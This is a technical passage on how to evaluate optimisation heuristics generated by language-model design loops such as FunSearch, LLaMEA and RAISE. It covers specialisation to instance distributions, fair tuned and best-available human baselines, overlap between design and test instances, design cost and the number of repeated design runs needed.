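They also looked for instances that suit each heuristic. An evolutionary algorithm started from lists with item sizes drawn uniformly from 20 to 100 and rearranged the items until the chosen heuristic used fewer bins than all the others. It found 100 such instances for every heuristic except Next-Fit, for a total of 900. Even FSW therefore beats all the others on some instances, but the search doesn't show how common those instances are.

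Sim and colleagues mapped the 900 instances by treating each list as a time series, reducing 209 features to ten and projecting these onto a plane. The instances where generated heuristics did best lay mostly apart from those where hand-designed ones did best, with some overlap in the middle. The instances where FS1, FS2 and Best-Fit did best shared a region, while those for FSW, EoH and EoC each had a separate one.

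The researchers then ran each heuristic on the 800 instances evolved for the other heuristics. FS2 came within 1% of the best result on 28% of them, FS1 on 20% and Best-Fit on 12%. FSW never came within 5%. FS2 had ranked eighth on the benchmark but generalised best here. However, all these instances used the item sizes for which FunSearch had designed it. On the independent datasets, the corresponding figures were 40% for Best-Fit, 30% for FS1 and 27% for FS2.

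### A simpler rule with the same advantage

Herrmann and Pallez asked whether the idea behind the generated heuristics could still work on a different distribution even if the programs could not. They could identify the idea behind FS1 from its code, and they replaced its list of conditions with two thresholds. The simplified version used the same number of bins as FS1 on 68.8% of instances and differed by fewer than two bins on the rest.

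FSW was much harder to understand, because its formula subtracts the neighbouring bin's score from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez had to treat it as a black box and compare its decisions with those of Worst-Fit, item by item. They found that FSW opens a new bin when Worst-Fit would leave less than about 20 units free, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code.

Both programs roughly follow one rule, which Herrmann and Pallez wrote with two parameters, $a$ and $b$:

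1. If the item fits into a bin and leaves at most $a$ units, use the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, use a bin that will have at least $b$ units left, chosen by First-Fit, Best-Fit or Worst-Fit.
3. If there is none, open a new bin.

Suppose $a=5$, $b=24$, and an item of size 50 arrives when three open bins have 60, 70 and 90 units left. Placing it would leave 10, 20 or 40 units, so the rule puts it in the third bin. Like FS1 in the earlier example, the rule avoids the unusable leftover of 10. It also avoids the leftover of 20, which only an item of exactly that size could fill. Keeping such bins open uses extra space at first, so the rule, like FS1, is worthwhile only on long lists.

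With these values and First-Fit in the second step, the rule used 2.71% fewer bins than Best-Fit on the uniform distribution and 0.71% fewer than FS1. On the Weibull distribution, a version with Worst-Fit, $a=1$ and $b=21$ beat Best-Fit by 3.39%, FSW by 0.12% and EoH by 0.15%. All the runs, including the search for good parameters, took a few minutes on a laptop.

The rule also did better than the generated heuristics on several other uniform and Weibull distributions. However, Herrmann and Pallez chose new values of $a$ and $b$ for each distribution and left the generated programs unchanged. They acknowledge that, with fixed parameters, their rule is as specialised as FS1. On short lists, the rule can use up to $c/(c-b)$ times the optimal number of bins, where $c$ is the capacity, which is 19% too many for $c=150$ and $b=24$. The rule's structure carries over to other distributions because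 its two meaningful parameters are much easier to retune than the constants in FSW. They also concede that already knowing a better rule existed gave them an advantage in looking for one.

### When a specialist is the right choice

A specialised algorithm is useful if the instances it handles in deployment resemble those it was designed on. A warehouse that packs the same range of products every day doesn't need an algorithm that works well on bins of 1.5 million units. On this view, FSW is a good algorithm, but the claim made for it is overstated. The evidence supports the claim that FSW uses fewer bins than Best-Fit on long lists with these Weibull sizes, but not that it is a better heuristic for online bin packing.

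How close the resemblance has to be depends on the size of the gain and the loss. Let $p$ be the share of familiar instances, $g$ the specialist's average gain on them and $\ell$ its average loss on all others. If all instances matter equally, the specialist is better on average when

$$p\,g>(1-p)\,\ell,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{\ell}{g+\ell}.$$

For FSW against Best-Fit, the figures above give $g=4.14-0.69=3.45$ and $\ell=113.21-5.85=107.36$ percentage points, so about 97% of the instances would have to be familiar for FSW to break even. A specialised algorithm with smaller losses on unfamiliar instances could break even with a much lower share of familiar ones. A user who can recognise familiar instances in advance can avoid the loss by running FSW on those and Best-Fit on the rest.

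Sim and colleagues cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch experiment and argue that such an expense needs to be justified if it produces only a narrowly specialised algorithm. That objection has become weaker, because a design run in *EoH-S* evaluates 2,000 heuristics in less than two hours on a single desktop processor, though the language model charges are extra. Designing a new specialised algorithm for each workload may therefore be reasonable.

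### Sets of complementary heuristics

One response to specialisation is to keep several specialists. The EoH-S system evolves a set $H$ of ten heuristics and scores it by the best result that any member achieves on each of $m$ design instances:

$$F(H)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_{h\in H} f_i(h),$$

where $f_i(h)$ is the excess of heuristic $h$ on instance $i$. Suppose heuristic A has an excess of 1% on short lists and 9% on long ones, B has the reverse, and C has 4% on both. If the two kinds are equally common, C is the best single heuristic, because A and B average 5%. But A and B together score 1%, which no single heuristic here can match. A conventional loop would discard both and keep C.

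The system designed its set of heuristics on 128 Weibull lists with bins of 100 units, and the tests used larger bins. With 10,000 items and bins of 200, the set's excess was 0.14%, against 1.54% for Best-Fit and 1.08% for the ten best heuristics of ReEvo, another design method. But with 1,000 items and bins of 500, it only matched Best-Fit. On four of five older bin-packing collections, the set improved on the best ten heuristics of its rivals by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. On the fifth, its excess was 9.5%, against 13.8% for theirs. *EoH-S* gives no Best-Fit results for these collections, so they don't show whether the set beats a human-designed baseline.

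A more basic problem with the comparison is that the set's score is achievable only if someone knows in advance which heuristic will do best. Online packing allows no second attempt, so a user can't try all ten and keep the best packing. A practical version would need a rule for choosing a heuristic early, and the rule's mistakes would reduce the gain. When all the data are available from the start, as in planning a delivery route, a user can run all ten heuristics and keep the best solution, though this takes ten times as much computation.

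*Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization Using LLMs* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests a set of four heuristics on problems with unfamiliar constraints. The system designed the heuristics using vehicle-routing problems with one extra constraint each, such as time windows or a limit on route length. On twelve other variants, mostly combinations of these constraints, the best of the four produced routes averaging 22.11 in length, against 22.55 for the strongest rival method and 23.69 for a simple nearest-customer rule. Xie and colleagues chose the best heuristic for each variant by its average on the test instances, so this result is also slightly optimistic.

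### Designing against hard instances

Another response is to aim for one heuristic that holds up when the instances shift. Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, add harder instances while the design run is under way. Ideally, their system would find

$$h^*=\arg\max_h\ \min_{s'\in B_\varepsilon(S)} \mathrm{eval}(h,s'),$$

the heuristic with the best worst-case result on all instances within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the design instances $S$. The distance is the average absolute difference between two instances' features. Every five generations, a small evolutionary search, which does not use the language model, looks within this distance for an instance on which the current best heuristic does badly. The system adds this instance to the design set and rescores every heuristic. It ranks them by their mean score, because a ranking by the worst score was too sensitive to single outliers.

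RAISE's design began with five Weibull lists, and the test covered 60 datasets with five other size distributions. The average excess was 1.95% for RAISE, about 2.10% for Best-Fit and about 5.5% for EoH. When Liu and colleagues switched off RAISE's search for hard instances, its excess was 3.60%. RAISE was much more robust than the other generated heuristics, but it led the human-designed baseline, Best-Fit, by only 0.15 percentage points, far less than FSW's lead of over three points on familiar Weibull lists. Best-Fit was better in three of the four settings with 1,000 items, and RAISE was better in all eight with 5,000 or 10,000.

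The result also depended on $\varepsilon$. On lists of 5,000 items with bins of capacity 200, Liu and colleagues tried four values, which gave excesses of 2.86%, 1.67%, 2.02% and 1.93%, compared with 1.95% for Best-Fit. Their main results use the value that gave 1.67%. If they chose it from these test results, part of the small lead over Best-Fit comes from that choice.

One possible reason for the heuristic's robustness is that its code scores a fit mainly by the ratio of the item's size to the bin's remaining room, so a change of units barely affects the score. FS2's formula lacks this property.

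Searching for hard instances helps only if the search varies the feature that makes the algorithm fail. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, tested RAISE on a problem in which requests to a language model arrive one by one, and the algorithm accepts or rejects each to fill a batch with the most valuable ones. They designed the heuristics using two days of request records from Microsoft's Azure service and tested them on five later days. On average, RAISE's heuristics improved on first-come, first-served by 35.5%, but they did worse on 7.4% of the request streams. When generated heuristics lost, it tended to be on short streams, where they rejected requests while waiting for better ones that never came. RAISE's search had changed the values of requests but not the length of the streams.

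Karimi and colleagues' own system, TAILOR, changes the score instead. For each stream it computes the difference

$$\Delta=\text{cost of the new heuristic}-\text{cost of the baseline}$$

and then averages the worst 5% of these differences. If 100 streams have worst differences of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4, the score is −0.4. All other differences are at most −4, so a negative score guarantees a better overall average too. TAILOR's heuristics improved on the baseline by only 12.3% on average, about a third of RAISE's gain, but they did worse than it on fewer than 0.01% of streams. A human-designed heuristic with a similar safeguard gained 6.2% and never lost. Which of these is preferable depends on how much harm a bad stream does. Karimi and colleagues designed for a stated workload and tested on later days of the same workload, so they make no claim about other kinds of request.

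### Evolving heuristics and instances together

Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri (2026), in *MOSAIC*, combine specialists with a search for new instances. Their system divides the space of instance features into a grid and stores in each cell a few instances and the heuristic that does best on them. For two heuristics $h_i$ and $h_j$ from distant cells, the language model writes a program that generates instances, and an evolutionary search maximises the cost ratio

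$$m(x)=\frac{f(h_i(x))}{f(h_j(x))}.$$

If the first heuristic's route has length 12 and the second's has length 10 on the same routing instance, the ratio is 1.2. The search is then reversed to find instances that favour the first heuristic. A decision tree identifies the features that separate the instances favouring each heuristic, and the language model uses this comparison to write new heuristics. The system keeps a new heuristic if it wins in some cells, even if its average performance is poor.

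Gungordu and colleagues tested the system on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and on knapsack and vehicle-routing problems. They designed the travelling salesman heuristics with 50 cities and tested them with up to 200, in several layouts. With the small model GPT-5-nano and 200 cities, the best of five heuristics on each instance produced trips 10.96% longer than a strong reference solution, compared with 14.05% for EoH-S. On knapsack problems with 500 items, where lower is better, the best of five scored 0.118% and a simple greedy heuristic scored 0.135%, but the best of three was worse than both at 0.177%.

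The new instances account for only a modest part of the improvement. When Gungordu and colleagues kept the original instances throughout, the average gap on the travelling salesman problem rose from 9.57% to 10.24%. Replacing the grid with an ordinary population that keeps the best average performers raised the gap to 13.12%, so preserving specialists mattered more than creating new instances for them. The only human-designed competitor was a greedy construction heuristic, whose tours of 200 cities were 27.84% longer than the reference. Beating such a weak baseline is weak evidence that the generated heuristics could compete with the best human-designed ones.

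## What is a fair human baseline?

Even a strong baseline can lose unfairly if it gets less time, less tuning or less information than the generated algorithm. The conditions of the comparison therefore matter as much as the choice of baseline.

### What has to match

Both algorithms should get the same budget, and every function evaluation counts towards it, including those spent on a starting sample or a final local search. The speed of the computer and the code affects the result only if the budget is in seconds, in which case both algorithms need the same hardware and preferably the same programming language. If a compiled baseline makes a million moves per second and a generated Python program makes 20,000, the baseline tries fifty times as many moves. The result may be useful to someone who will run both programs as they are, but it is poor evidence about the ideas behind them.

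Stopping rules can leave part of a baseline's budget unused. CMA-ES programs usually stop when progress stalls. If the baseline stops after 3,000 of its 10,000 evaluations and the generated algorithm uses all 10,000, the baseline has 7,000 fewer evaluations in which to improve its result. *Adaptive Multi Mode* (Bodner, 2026) introduces AMM, an optimiser that probes the function during a run and picks a suitable classical method. Bodner avoided the stopping problem by restarting AMM's competitors until they had used the whole budget or reached the final target.

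Two baselines with the same name can perform differently. Bodner scored each algorithm by the share of 51 target values it reached within the budget. The targets ranged from $10^2$ down to $10^{-8}$ above the optimum. The restarted CMA-ES in these experiments scored 0.020 to 0.057 lower than a version of the same algorithm in the public archive of BBOB results. The two were run on different problem instances and perhaps used different restart procedures, and Bodner did not test which difference mattered.

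The algorithms should also have the same information. ERADS, the best algorithm from LLaMEA's experiment, raises one parameter in proportion to the share of the budget it has used, so it has to know the budget in advance. This is legitimate if users will also know their budget in advance, but then the baseline's settings should suit that budget too.

Tuning effort is the hardest condition to match, because a design loop adjusts an algorithm's constants while it writes the code. A baseline with default settings has had no such tuning on the design instances. Van Stein and Bäck tried to improve ERADS's constants with SMAC, a tuning program similar to irace. After 5,000 trials, the new settings did not perform significantly better in five dimensions, so the loop had already tuned ERADS well. A later version of the system, LLaMEA-HPO, runs SMAC on every candidate inside the loop, according to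 *Quick Start*, the documentation from van Stein's research group, XAI-LIACS.

Bodner acknowledges this problem in AMM's results. During development, 67 of AMM's 160 settings were changed from their defaults, while the competitors were not tuned. AMM's lead over restarted CMA-ES, between 0.121 and 0.312 depending on the budget, therefore includes an unknown contribution from tuning.

### Default, tuned and best-available baselines

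| Baseline | What it is | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Default | A standard algorithm with its recommended settings | Would someone who uses the standard program unchanged gain by switching? |
| Tuned | The same algorithm, adjusted on the design instances with comparable effort | Is new code better than new settings for old code? |
| Best available | The strongest known algorithm for this kind of problem and budget | Does the generated algorithm improve on the state of the art? |

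A tuned baseline should face the same restrictions as the generated algorithm. In *Explainable Benchmarking for Iterative Optimization Heuristics*, Van Stein, Vermetten and colleagues (2024) ran thousands of versions of CMA-ES on BBOB. In five dimensions, the best single version had an average area score (AOCC) of 0.67. Choosing the best version for each of the 24 functions would have raised this to 0.75, but a user facing an unknown function can't make that choice. Comparing one generated algorithm with 24 specialised versions of CMA-ES would therefore be unfair.

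The best available algorithm often depends on the evaluation budget. In Bodner's tests, with 10 evaluations per dimension, restarted CMA-ES reached 5.2% of the targets. SLSQP, a classical method that estimates the slope of the function and follows it downhill, reached 15.8%. With 1,000 evaluations per dimension, CMA-ES reached 59.8% and SLSQP reached 51.8%.

The choice of baseline mattered during AMM's development. An early version led restarted CMA-ES by 0.116 and was predicted to lead SLSQP by 0.10 to 0.25, but SLSQP led it by 0.032. If CMA-ES had been the only baseline, the early version would have looked like a clear success. Bodner then added methods like SLSQP to AMM.

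A fair baseline also depends on the benchmark. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) compares learned optimisers with CMA-ES, differential evolution and three refinements of differential evolution. CMA-ES had the lowest average score of these five, 0.834, against 0.862 for plain differential evolution and 0.875 for the best refinement. A generated algorithm could beat CMA-ES on this benchmark and still lose to plain differential evolution, a much simpler method.

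A well-known baseline may also malfunction. NGOpt, an automatic algorithm selector in a widely used library, reached 50.1% of Bodner's targets in five dimensions with 300 evaluations per dimension, but only 17.7% with 1,000. Bodner traced the drop to a rule that switches NGOpt to nine short runs of CMA-ES at larger budgets. Running a baseline at several budgets is an easy way to find such faults, since a larger budget should not make the result much worse.

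### LLaMEA against three baselines

Van Stein and Bäck's 2024 experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so it is out of date as a measure of what language models can do. It is still a useful example because it includes human baselines of different strengths.

They combined the three models with three versions of the design loop and did five design runs of each combination. At 100 candidates per run, this produced 4,500 algorithms, of which 843 failed to execute. The best algorithm from each of the nine combinations went on to a final test on the 24 BBOB functions in five dimensions, with 10,000 evaluations per solver run. ERADS had the highest area score of the nine:

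| Algorithm | Area score | ERADS's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned CMA-ES | 0.742 | −0.009 |
| ERADS (generated) | 0.733 | – |
| Default CMA-ES | 0.703 | 0.030 |
| Differential evolution | 0.628 | 0.105 |

ERADS therefore beats two baselines and scores slightly below the third. Of the other eight finalists, seven scored between default CMA-ES and differential evolution, and one scored below both. According to the abstract, LLaMEA generated multiple algorithms that outperform CMA-ES and differential evolution. By area score, only ERADS beat both, and only when CMA-ES used its default settings.

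The tuned CMA-ES came from the search by van Stein and colleagues, who tested 15,840 versions of CMA-ES and 36,288 of differential evolution. Van Stein and Bäck took the version with the best average score in five dimensions with 10,000 evaluations, and treat it as a reasonable upper bound on what tuning an algorithm to this benchmark can achieve. ERADS came within 0.009 of its score, which is a strong result but doesn't support the claim that ERADS beats the best human baseline.

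The tuned CMA-ES had scored 0.667 in the original search, not 0.742. The two publications calculate the area slightly differently and may have used different instances. Anyone who compared ERADS's 0.733 with the older 0.667 would wrongly conclude that ERADS had won easily. For a fair comparison, both algorithms need to run in the same test program on the same instances.

### Did the test instances overlap with the design instances?

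LLaMEA designed ERADS using the first three instances of each function, and van Stein and colleagues chose the tuned CMA-ES using the first five. The final test used five instances, which van Stein and Bäck describe as additional but do not number. If these were the first five, the test reused three instances from the design of ERADS and all five from the search for the tuned CMA-ES.

Such an overlap would matter most for the comparison with default CMA-ES, which nobody selected using those instances. ERADS leads it by 0.030, about as much as the winners of LLaMEA design runs lost on new instances in Xu and colleagues' experiments. The final test repeated the solver runs, which should have removed some of the luck from the design scores. But ERADS was also the best of nine finalists on that test, which adds a little luck back. The lead may be real, but this test is weak evidence for it.

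Newer software from the same group makes users list the design and test instances separately, but an example in XAI-LIACS's *Quick Start* uses instances 1 to 5 for design and 5 to 15 for testing, so instance 5 is in both sets. One shared instance among eleven test instances would rarely change the conclusion, but a program can easily check for overlap before the first run.

### A tuned baseline can overfit too

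Van Stein and Bäck also ran the finalists in 10 and 20 dimensions, where ERADS did poorly. Two other generated algorithms beat the tuned CMA-ES for the first 2,000 evaluations, but by about 10,000 evaluations CMA-ES was clearly ahead. Its advantage came mainly from the two hardest functions.

The tuned CMA-ES also did worse than the default version in 10 and 20 dimensions. Its settings had performed best in five dimensions, and the search by van Stein and colleagues picked different ones in 30. The best version in 30 dimensions sampled its points differently, used a population of 14 instead of 20 and left out covariance adaptation, the feature that gives CMA-ES its name. A baseline tuned in five dimensions is therefore weak in 20, and beating it there would prove less than beating the default.

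Comparing tuned algorithms in 20 dimensions would require tuning both sides again. Van Stein and Bäck retuned ERADS using SMAC, raising its population from 50 to 75 and more than doubling the weight of one component. This improved its performance in 20 dimensions. They compared the retuned version with the original ERADS but not with a CMA-ES tuned for 20 dimensions.

Bodner later ran ERADS on BBOB instances 101 to 110, in 2 to 40 dimensions. With 1,000 evaluations per dimension, ERADS reached 43.8% of the targets, and CMA-ES with restarts reached 59.8%. The instances, most of the dimensions and all the budgets were new. At the smallest budget in low dimensions, ERADS used all its evaluations on the 50 random points of its first population. The result shows that ERADS is a poor general replacement for CMA-ES, but leaves open whether ERADS wins in five dimensions with 10,000 evaluations.

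Bodner's results on MA-BBOB, which mixes BBOB functions, come closer to those conditions. In five dimensions with 10,000 evaluations, AMM and ERADS had almost equal area scores. AMM trailed restarted CMA-ES by 0.026 to 0.064 across the tests in two and five dimensions. This suggests that CMA-ES would also beat ERADS there, although Bodner took ERADS's results from an archive with only one run per problem.

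### The nearest known relative

The full name of ERADS is ERADS_QuantumFluxUltraRefined, but van Stein and Bäck found that the code is very similar to standard differential evolution. That method keeps a population of points and forms a new one by adding the scaled difference of two points to a third, $v=x_1+F(x_2-x_3)$. It then mixes $v$ with an existing point and keeps the result if it is better. ERADS uses

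$$v=x_1+F(x_{\text{best}}-x_1)+F(x_2-x_3)+0.3\,F\,m,$$

where $x_{\text{best}}$ is the best point so far and $m$ is a running average of recent successful steps. The factor $F$ rises from 0.55 to 0.85 during the run.

For a single coordinate with $x_1=1$, $x_{\text{best}}=2$, $x_2=3.5$, $x_3=3$, $m=0.4$ and $F=0.6$, standard differential evolution places the new point at 1.3. Adding the pull towards the best point, which human designers already used, moves it to 1.9. Adding the memory term $m$, which van Stein and Bäck believe to be new, moves it to 1.972.

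They consider ERADS most similar to JADE, a human-designed version of differential evolution that adjusts its parameters towards values that have recently worked. JADE may also keep an archive of earlier solutions, whereas ERADS has no archive and its parameters follow a fixed schedule. Yet the final test included only differential evolution, not JADE. ERADS's lead of 0.105 could come from the memory term, the pull towards the best point or better constants.

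In five dimensions, the SMAC experiment reduced the weight of the memory term from 0.3 to about 0.1 and made $F$ fall during the run instead of rise, without significantly changing performance. Neither the original weight nor the rising schedule therefore seems essential, but a proper test of the memory term would switch it off and change nothing else.

The baselines should include the known algorithm most similar to the generated one, because comparing the two separates the effect of the model's new code from the effect of what it borrowed. If JADE had also scored 0.733, ERADS would still be a useful program, but there would be little reason to credit its new parts. Some of the 36,288 versions of differential evolution in the earlier search would have been suitable baselines, since they had an archive and adjusted their parameters based on past successes.

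### Equal tuning in the CMSA study

Chacón Sartori and Blum (2025), in *Improving Existing Optimization Algorithms with LLMs*, compared an algorithm with the version it came from and tuned both. They asked GPT-4o to improve a C++ program of about 400 lines, written by the inventor of the method it uses, CMSA (Construct, Merge, Solve & Adapt). The program looks for the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them. In each round, it builds several solutions, merges their vertices into a smaller problem and passes this to an exact solver. It then raises the age of the vertices that the solver leaves out, and eventually drops them from the smaller problem.

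The original program builds its solutions mainly from vertices with few neighbours. GPT-4o suggested considering their age as well, with the weight

$$w(v)=\frac{1}{2+\text{age}(v)}+\frac{1}{1+\text{degree}(v)},$$

where the degree is the number of neighbours. Suppose one vertex has degree 1 and age 2, and another has degree 3 and age −1, which means that it is not in the smaller problem. The original rule prefers the first. The weights are 0.75 and 1.25, so random choices based on them favour the second, which the solver has not yet considered. A second variant added a term meant to make the choices more diverse.

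Chacón Sartori and Blum tuned the original and both variants with irace on the same 48 graphs, one for each combination of three graph types, four sizes and four densities. They then ran each program once on 1,440 other graphs, 30 per combination. All the runs used the same computer cluster and the same time limits, which ranged from 150 to 600 seconds depending on the size of the graph.

Both variants had significantly better average ranks than the original on all three graph types, and their advantage grew on larger and denser graphs. The first variant beat the second, so the extra diversity did not help. GPT-4o also rewrote the code of both variants with more elaborate data structures, but this did not significantly change the results.

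Because the programming language, hardware, time limit and tuning matched, the new rule for choosing vertices is the most likely reason for the improvement. A researcher had to correct GPT-4o's formula, which could divide by zero, so the model and a human expert share the credit. The study is good evidence that the change improved CMSA, but not that the result is the best available method, because it included no other algorithm for this problem.

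In *Combinatorial Optimization for All* (Chacón Sartori and Blum, 2025), the same researchers asked five language models to improve ten textbook Python programs for the travelling salesman problem. They tuned every program that had parameters and made random choices, which came to seven originals and 35 generated versions. At least one generated version beat the original in nine of the ten cases. The exception was Q-learning, which learns by trial and error which city to visit next.

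However, each original competed with five generated versions, and only one had to beat it. Some versions were worse than the original. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's version of ant colony optimisation, for example, lost on nine of ten instances. Tuning every program equally does not make up for the extra attempts. A fairer test would use validation instances to choose one of the five versions, then compare only that one with the original.

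### Should the cost of design count?

The cost of designing ERADS makes no difference to someone who downloads the finished program, just as a user of CMA-ES does not pay for the research behind it. It does matter to someone who is deciding whether to start a design run for a new problem. Let $C_g$ be the cost of the design, $C_b$ the cost of tuning the baseline, and $r_g$ and $r_b$ what each algorithm then spends per use to reach the required quality. If the generated algorithm is cheaper per use, the design pays off when the number of uses $N$ satisfies

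$$N>\frac{C_g-C_b}{r_b-r_g}.$$

A LLaMEA design run takes 216 million function evaluations. Suppose the resulting algorithm reaches the required quality in 8,000 evaluations, while default CMA-ES needs 10,000. It then takes 108,000 uses to save as many evaluations as the design run took. If tuning CMA-ES takes 100 million evaluations and brings it down to 8,500, the generated algorithm saves only 500 per use and needs 232,000 uses to make up for the 116 million extra evaluations its design took. Tuning the baseline more than doubles the number of uses required, even though the tuning evaluations are counted.

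The calculation should also include failed design runs. If only one run in five produces an algorithm this good, finding one takes five runs on average, and the algorithm must be used 540,000 times to break even with default CMA-ES. This figure excludes language model fees and the researchers' time.

The calculation changes when the algorithm is designed on fast test functions and then applied to a slow problem. If a test function takes ten microseconds, 216 million evaluations take 36 minutes. If each evaluation in the application is a one-minute simulation, needing 2,000 fewer of them saves 33 hours on the first use. The algorithm saves this time only if its advantage carries over from the test functions to the simulation, which is far from certain.

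The human side can be the more expensive one. In five dimensions alone, the search that produced the tuned CMA-ES used

$$52{,}128\times 24\times 5\times 5\times 10{,}000\approx 313\text{ billion}$$

evaluations, about 32 times the 9.72 billion of LLaMEA's entire experiment. *IOH-Xplainer* (2024), the published code and data for that search, puts the running time at a month on 120 processor cores. Van Stein and colleagues wanted to understand how every component affects performance, so they tested all the combinations. A tuning program such as irace or SMAC would have needed far fewer. Still, by this measure ERADS came within 0.009 of a baseline that had received much more computation.

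Researchers can make such calculations only if they record how much computation they used. Bodner's log for AMM lists 92 batches of experiments and 29 confirmation runs but not the total computation, so nobody can work out how many times AMM would have to be used to save as much computation as its design took.

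## How many repetitions are needed, and of what?

Even against a fair baseline, an algorithm can win or lose by luck. Results vary by chance across design runs, problem instances and random seeds, so each of these needs its own repetitions.

### The variance of an average lead

Suppose a researcher does $R$ design runs, tests the algorithm from each run on the same $I$ instances, and uses $S$ seeds for every combination of algorithm and instance. Let $y_{ris}$ be the lead over the baseline of the algorithm from design run $r$, on instance $i$ with seed $s$. A simple model splits this lead into

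$$y_{ris}=\mu+D_r+T_i+G_{ri}+\varepsilon_{ris}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average lead and $D_r$ is how much better or worse than average the algorithm from run $r$ is. $T_i$ is how far instance $i$ favours all the generated algorithms, $G_{ri}$ is how far it favours this one in particular, and $\varepsilon_{ris}$ is the luck of the seed. If these parts are independent, the average of all the leads has variance

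$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma_D^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_T^2}{I}+\frac{\sigma_G^2}{RI}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{RIS}.$$

The standard error is the square root of the variance of the measured average, and it gives the typical distance between that average and the true one. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) derives the formula for two crossed factors, such as the customers and films in a set of ratings. The seeds add the final term.

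More seeds reduce only $\sigma_S^2/(RIS)$. More instances reduce every term except $\sigma_D^2/R$, which falls only with more design runs. If the claim is about one finished program, $\sigma_D^2$ does not apply and the variance is $(\sigma_T^2+\sigma_G^2)/I+\sigma_S^2/(IS)$. If the claim is that a design method usually beats the baseline, the variance includes $\sigma_D^2/R$, which is often the largest term. When two design methods are compared, the variance includes one such term for each method.

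Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 between design runs and 0.10 between seeds, and leave out the instance terms. With 5 design runs, 50 instances and 10 seeds, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05^2}{5}+\frac{0.10^2}{2{,}500}}=\sqrt{0.000500+0.000004}\approx 0.022.$$

Doubling either the seeds or the design runs adds 2,500 solver runs. Doubling the seeds leaves the standard error at 0.022, while doubling the design runs lowers it to 0.016. But five more LLaMEA design runs take more than a billion evaluations, compared with 25 million for 2,500 solver runs at 10,000 evaluations each.

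A single program can be tested on more instances or with more seeds per instance. Suppose its lead varies between instances with a standard deviation of 0.08, seeds add a standard deviation of 0.10 as before, and 500 solver runs are available. Fifty instances with ten seeds each give a standard error of 0.012, while 500 instances with one seed each give 0.006. Campelo and Wanner (2019), in *Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms*, credit this result to Mauro Birattari, who showed that using as many instances as possible gives the most accurate average, even with a single run on each. However, one run per instance shows little about how the algorithm behaves on any particular instance.

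A common error is to treat all the solver runs as independent. In the example with 50 instances and ten seeds, this gives a standard error of 0.006, which would be correct for 500 instances but is half the true value. Campelo and Wanner call this error pseudoreplication and stress that the effective sample size is the number of instances. By the same reasoning, the effective sample size for claims about a design method is the number of design runs. In the earlier example with five design runs, treating all 2,500 solver runs as independent would give a standard error of 0.002, a tenth of the true value.

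### How much design runs differ

In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) had a language model write programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among several services. They compared an evolutionary loop with plain prompting, which requests each program afresh and keeps the best. They gave each method ten design runs of 64 proposals. On 200 held-out simulations, the loop's programs scored 0.327 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.192 between design runs. Plain prompting scored 0.158, with a standard deviation of 0.160.

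The loop's average is twice as high, but the difference of 0.169 has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.192^2}{10}+\frac{0.160^2}{10}}\approx 0.079,$$

which gives a 95% interval from about 0.00 to 0.34. Ten design runs are therefore barely enough to show that the loop is better. With three per method, the standard error would be 0.144, almost as large as the difference itself.

The variation was much smaller when the loop started from a good program. The standard deviation was 0.045 when it started from a rule written by an expert, and 0.007 when it started from the best program of an earlier search. *ReVEL* (2026) reports ten design runs with another system, for travelling salesman problems of 20 to 200 cities. The standard deviation ranged from 1.8% to 16.2% of the average gap to the optimum. Because the variation differs so much between settings, a researcher needs a few pilot runs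 to estimate it before deciding how many runs to do.

Those runs also have to be independent. In *The Price of an Explanation* (2026), eight searches with the same seed and the same initial samples still solved between 63.3 and 68.3 of 120 tasks, because the provider's language model did not always return the same answers. Fixing a seed therefore doesn't make a design run reproducible, but it can hide variation. In a version with a smaller budget, the standard deviation was 0.19 tasks when four repeats shared their initial samples and 2.24 when three repeats drew new ones. An error bar based on the shared samples would have been about ten times too small.

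*AutoAssumption* (2026), on the design of algorithms for machine-learning systems, repeated each search three times. It acknowledges that the repeats of its own method largely followed the same sequence of moves, so the spread between them understates how much independent searches would differ.

### How many design runs are enough

If the measured standard deviation between design runs is 0.05, a 95% interval for the average extends this far on either side:

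| Design runs | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 0.036 |
| 20 | 0.023 |

The interval for three runs is so wide partly because three scores give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

To plan a comparison of two design methods, a researcher has to choose $\delta$, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Campelo and Wanner recommend fixing it before the experiment. An 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% level takes roughly

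$$R\approx\frac{16\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

design runs per method. With $\sigma_D=0.05$, this means 16 runs to detect a difference of 0.05 and 100 runs to detect one of 0.02. Many small differences between design methods are therefore too expensive to establish.

The claim that a method reliably beats the baseline is a claim about its success rate across design runs. If all $R$ runs produce a winner, the success rate is at least $0.05^{1/R}$ with 95% confidence. Five successes out of five support a rate of at least 55%, ten out of ten support 74%, and it takes 29 out of 29 to support 90%. These bounds assume that each algorithm is tested precisely enough to tell whether it really won.

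Some users don't care about the average design run, because they will do several and keep the best result. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, examined how this changes the ranking of methods. They note that studies usually do one design run per method and sometimes up to three. They did forty for each of three search strategies on five tasks, and calculated the expected best score of $k$ runs from the $n$ observed scores, sorted from lowest, $x_{(1)}$, to highest, $x_{(n)}$:

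$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of }k]=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\frac{\binom{j-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,x_{(j)}.$$

If three design runs score 0.50, 0.54 and 0.60, the expected score of one run is their mean, 0.547. The three possible pairs have best scores of 0.54, 0.60 and 0.60, so the expected best of two runs is 0.58.

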